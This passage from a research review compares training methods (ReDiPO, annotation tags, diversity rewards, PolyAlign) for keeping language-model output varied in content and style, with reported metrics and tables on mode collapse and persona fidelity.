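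ReDiPO's drawbacks were small and varied by model. Llama followed 68% of instructions that can be checked precisely, down from 74%, and Qwen's conversation score fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10. OLMo did slightly better on both tests. All three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests, though the differences were within the margins of error.

When Samuel and colleagues picked pairs at random from the same filtered answers, OLMo's variety stayed near its starting level, at 5.76. DPO on this data had little effect on variety unless the pairs favoured distinctive answers. The main ablations don't include a version without the base model's answers, so it is unclear how much those answers contributed.

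The rewriting step makes ReDiPO poorly suited to restoring style. If the base model wrote "ya prob, what time", the assistant would rewrite it in its own style before training. Leaving out this step reduced OLMo's variety to 6.64, so expressing different ideas in one style helped the model learn to vary its ideas. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover stylistic variation.

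### Tags that preserve subject matter

Changing the preference pairs may come too late if SFT has already narrowed the model. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, changed pre-training and SFT instead, and didn't use preference training at all. They separated the choice of subject from the choice of words:

P(answer) = sum over tags of P(tags | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, tags)

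A language model tagged passages of pre-training text with details such as topic, location and characters, and new models learned to write these tags before each passage. During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models learned from the answers but almost never from the tags, so their range of subjects stayed close to what they had learned in pre-training. The finished model responds to a prompt by writing tags first, then an answer that matches them.

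For stories by a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the average entropy of eight features, including genre and location, was 8.56 in the ordinary base model, 6.88 after SFT and 8.30 with the tags. The method therefore removed about 85% of the drop in entropy. If the model skipped the tags when answering, the average entropy fell to 7.01.

This supports the view that narrow SFT data reduces variety before any rater is involved. But the tags describe content, and the method deliberately lets SFT change the wording. Its stories could be set in Baghdad, on a farm or on Mars and still sound like the same narrator. Adding tags for formality or punctuation would test whether the method can also preserve style.

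### When meaning spreads but style narrows

Generated essays can be as varied in meaning as human essays but much less varied in style. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays of each kind on the same topics. The mean distance in meaning was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the generated ones, while the mean distance in style was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the generated ones. The essays covered many topics, which raises the variety in meaning for both groups, so the comparison doesn't show how varied a model's answers to one prompt would be.

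Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, tested whether training for one kind of variety produces the other. They further trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on fiction, then added 60% of the weight changes that had turned the original base model into an assistant. Adding more of these changes made the stories more reliable but less varied, which is further evidence that post-training as a whole narrows output.

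They then used reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. The first was for distance in meaning between ten stories written to the same prompt, and the second was for an even spread of genres, tones and styles, and for different named entities. A language model labelled each story's style as descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy, and its tone as humorous, sombre or neutral. In the table, a higher style or tone score means a more even spread.

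| Model | Distance in meaning | Style | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.125 | 0.291 | 0.345 |
| After training on fiction | 0.174 | 0.546 | 0.532 |
| Then rewarded for distance in meaning | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.360 |
| Then rewarded for varied story features | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.667 |

Rewarding distance in meaning more than halved the style score, taking it below the original assistant's. The other reward produced almost the same distance in meaning and improved style too. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also trained a model with DQO, and its style score was 0.294, almost the same as the original assistant's. These results make it risky to assume that DivPO or ReDiPO made style more varied just because they made content more varied.

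The three style labels are broad, though, and wouldn't distinguish "ya prob" from "yes, probably". An even spread is also an arbitrary target, since few writers divide their stories equally between funny, gloomy and neutral ones. Human raters did notice the added variety, giving sets of five stories an average diversity score of 3.87 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for DQO.

An unwanted change of style can also raise the embedding score. *Creative Priming* (2026) measured length, lists and function words in answers from DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that rewards variety. DARLING made answers longer and doubled the use of lists, and much of its apparent novelty came from style rather than content. More lists would move the text toward a typical chatbot's style rather than Dana's.

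### Matching how people reply in each situation

A developer who wants a model's writing to vary as much as people's does needs to know how much people vary and in which situations. In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) grouped human replies in English and Chinese by language, length, type of response and whether the conversation had one turn or several. For each group, they recorded the range of various linguistic features between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

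A reply's distance from its group is zero if every feature falls within the human range. Suppose the range for words per sentence is 3 to 13 and a reply averages 18. The reply is 5 words over, and the range is 10 words wide, so this feature scores 0.5. The distance is the average score over all the features.

PolyAlign first uses SFT with equal total weight for each group, so that common kinds of conversation don't dominate. It then adds a term to the DPO loss:

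added term = λ × [ q × distance(chosen) + (1 − q) × distance(rejected) ]

Here λ sets the term's weight, and q is σ(β × (log π(chosen) − log π(rejected))), which rises as the model gives the chosen answer more probability relative to the rejected one. A trained network estimates the distances. The new term reinforces the preference label when the chosen answer is closer to the human range and works against the label when it is farther away.

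People rated the English replies for coherence of style and tried to identify the situation from the reply:

| Training | Coherence of style | Situation identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 52% |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.22 | 48% |
| Ordinary SFT | 3.84 | 64% |
| SFT with equal group weights | 4.34 | 78% |
| Full PolyAlign | 4.41 | 82% |

The Chinese results had the same order. These ratings measure style more directly than any measure in the DivPO or ReDiPO experiments, and they suggest that a model can learn to suit its style to the occasion. Most of the gain came from the reweighted SFT, and the change to preference training contributed only a little.

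The preference stage may even have reduced variety. In all four models and both languages, the overall distribution of replies was less like the human one after the full method than after reweighted SFT alone. The distance formula may explain this, because it keeps replies within the human range without requiring them to fill it. A model can score zero by giving every reply the same middling sentence length. The full method also failed badly in some of the Chinese tests, where features strayed far outside the human range.

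PolyAlign's groups are defined by occasion rather than by person. Dana and the retired judge may both be chatting with a friend, and both of their replies may fall within the human range, so a model that swapped their styles would receive no penalty.

None of these experiments tested persona fidelity. The "personas" in the DivPO paper are records of a name, a city and a job, and those in one of Springer and colleagues' experiments are labels on stories. A suitable test would compare what Dana and the judge really wrote with each model's replies for them, before and after each change to training.
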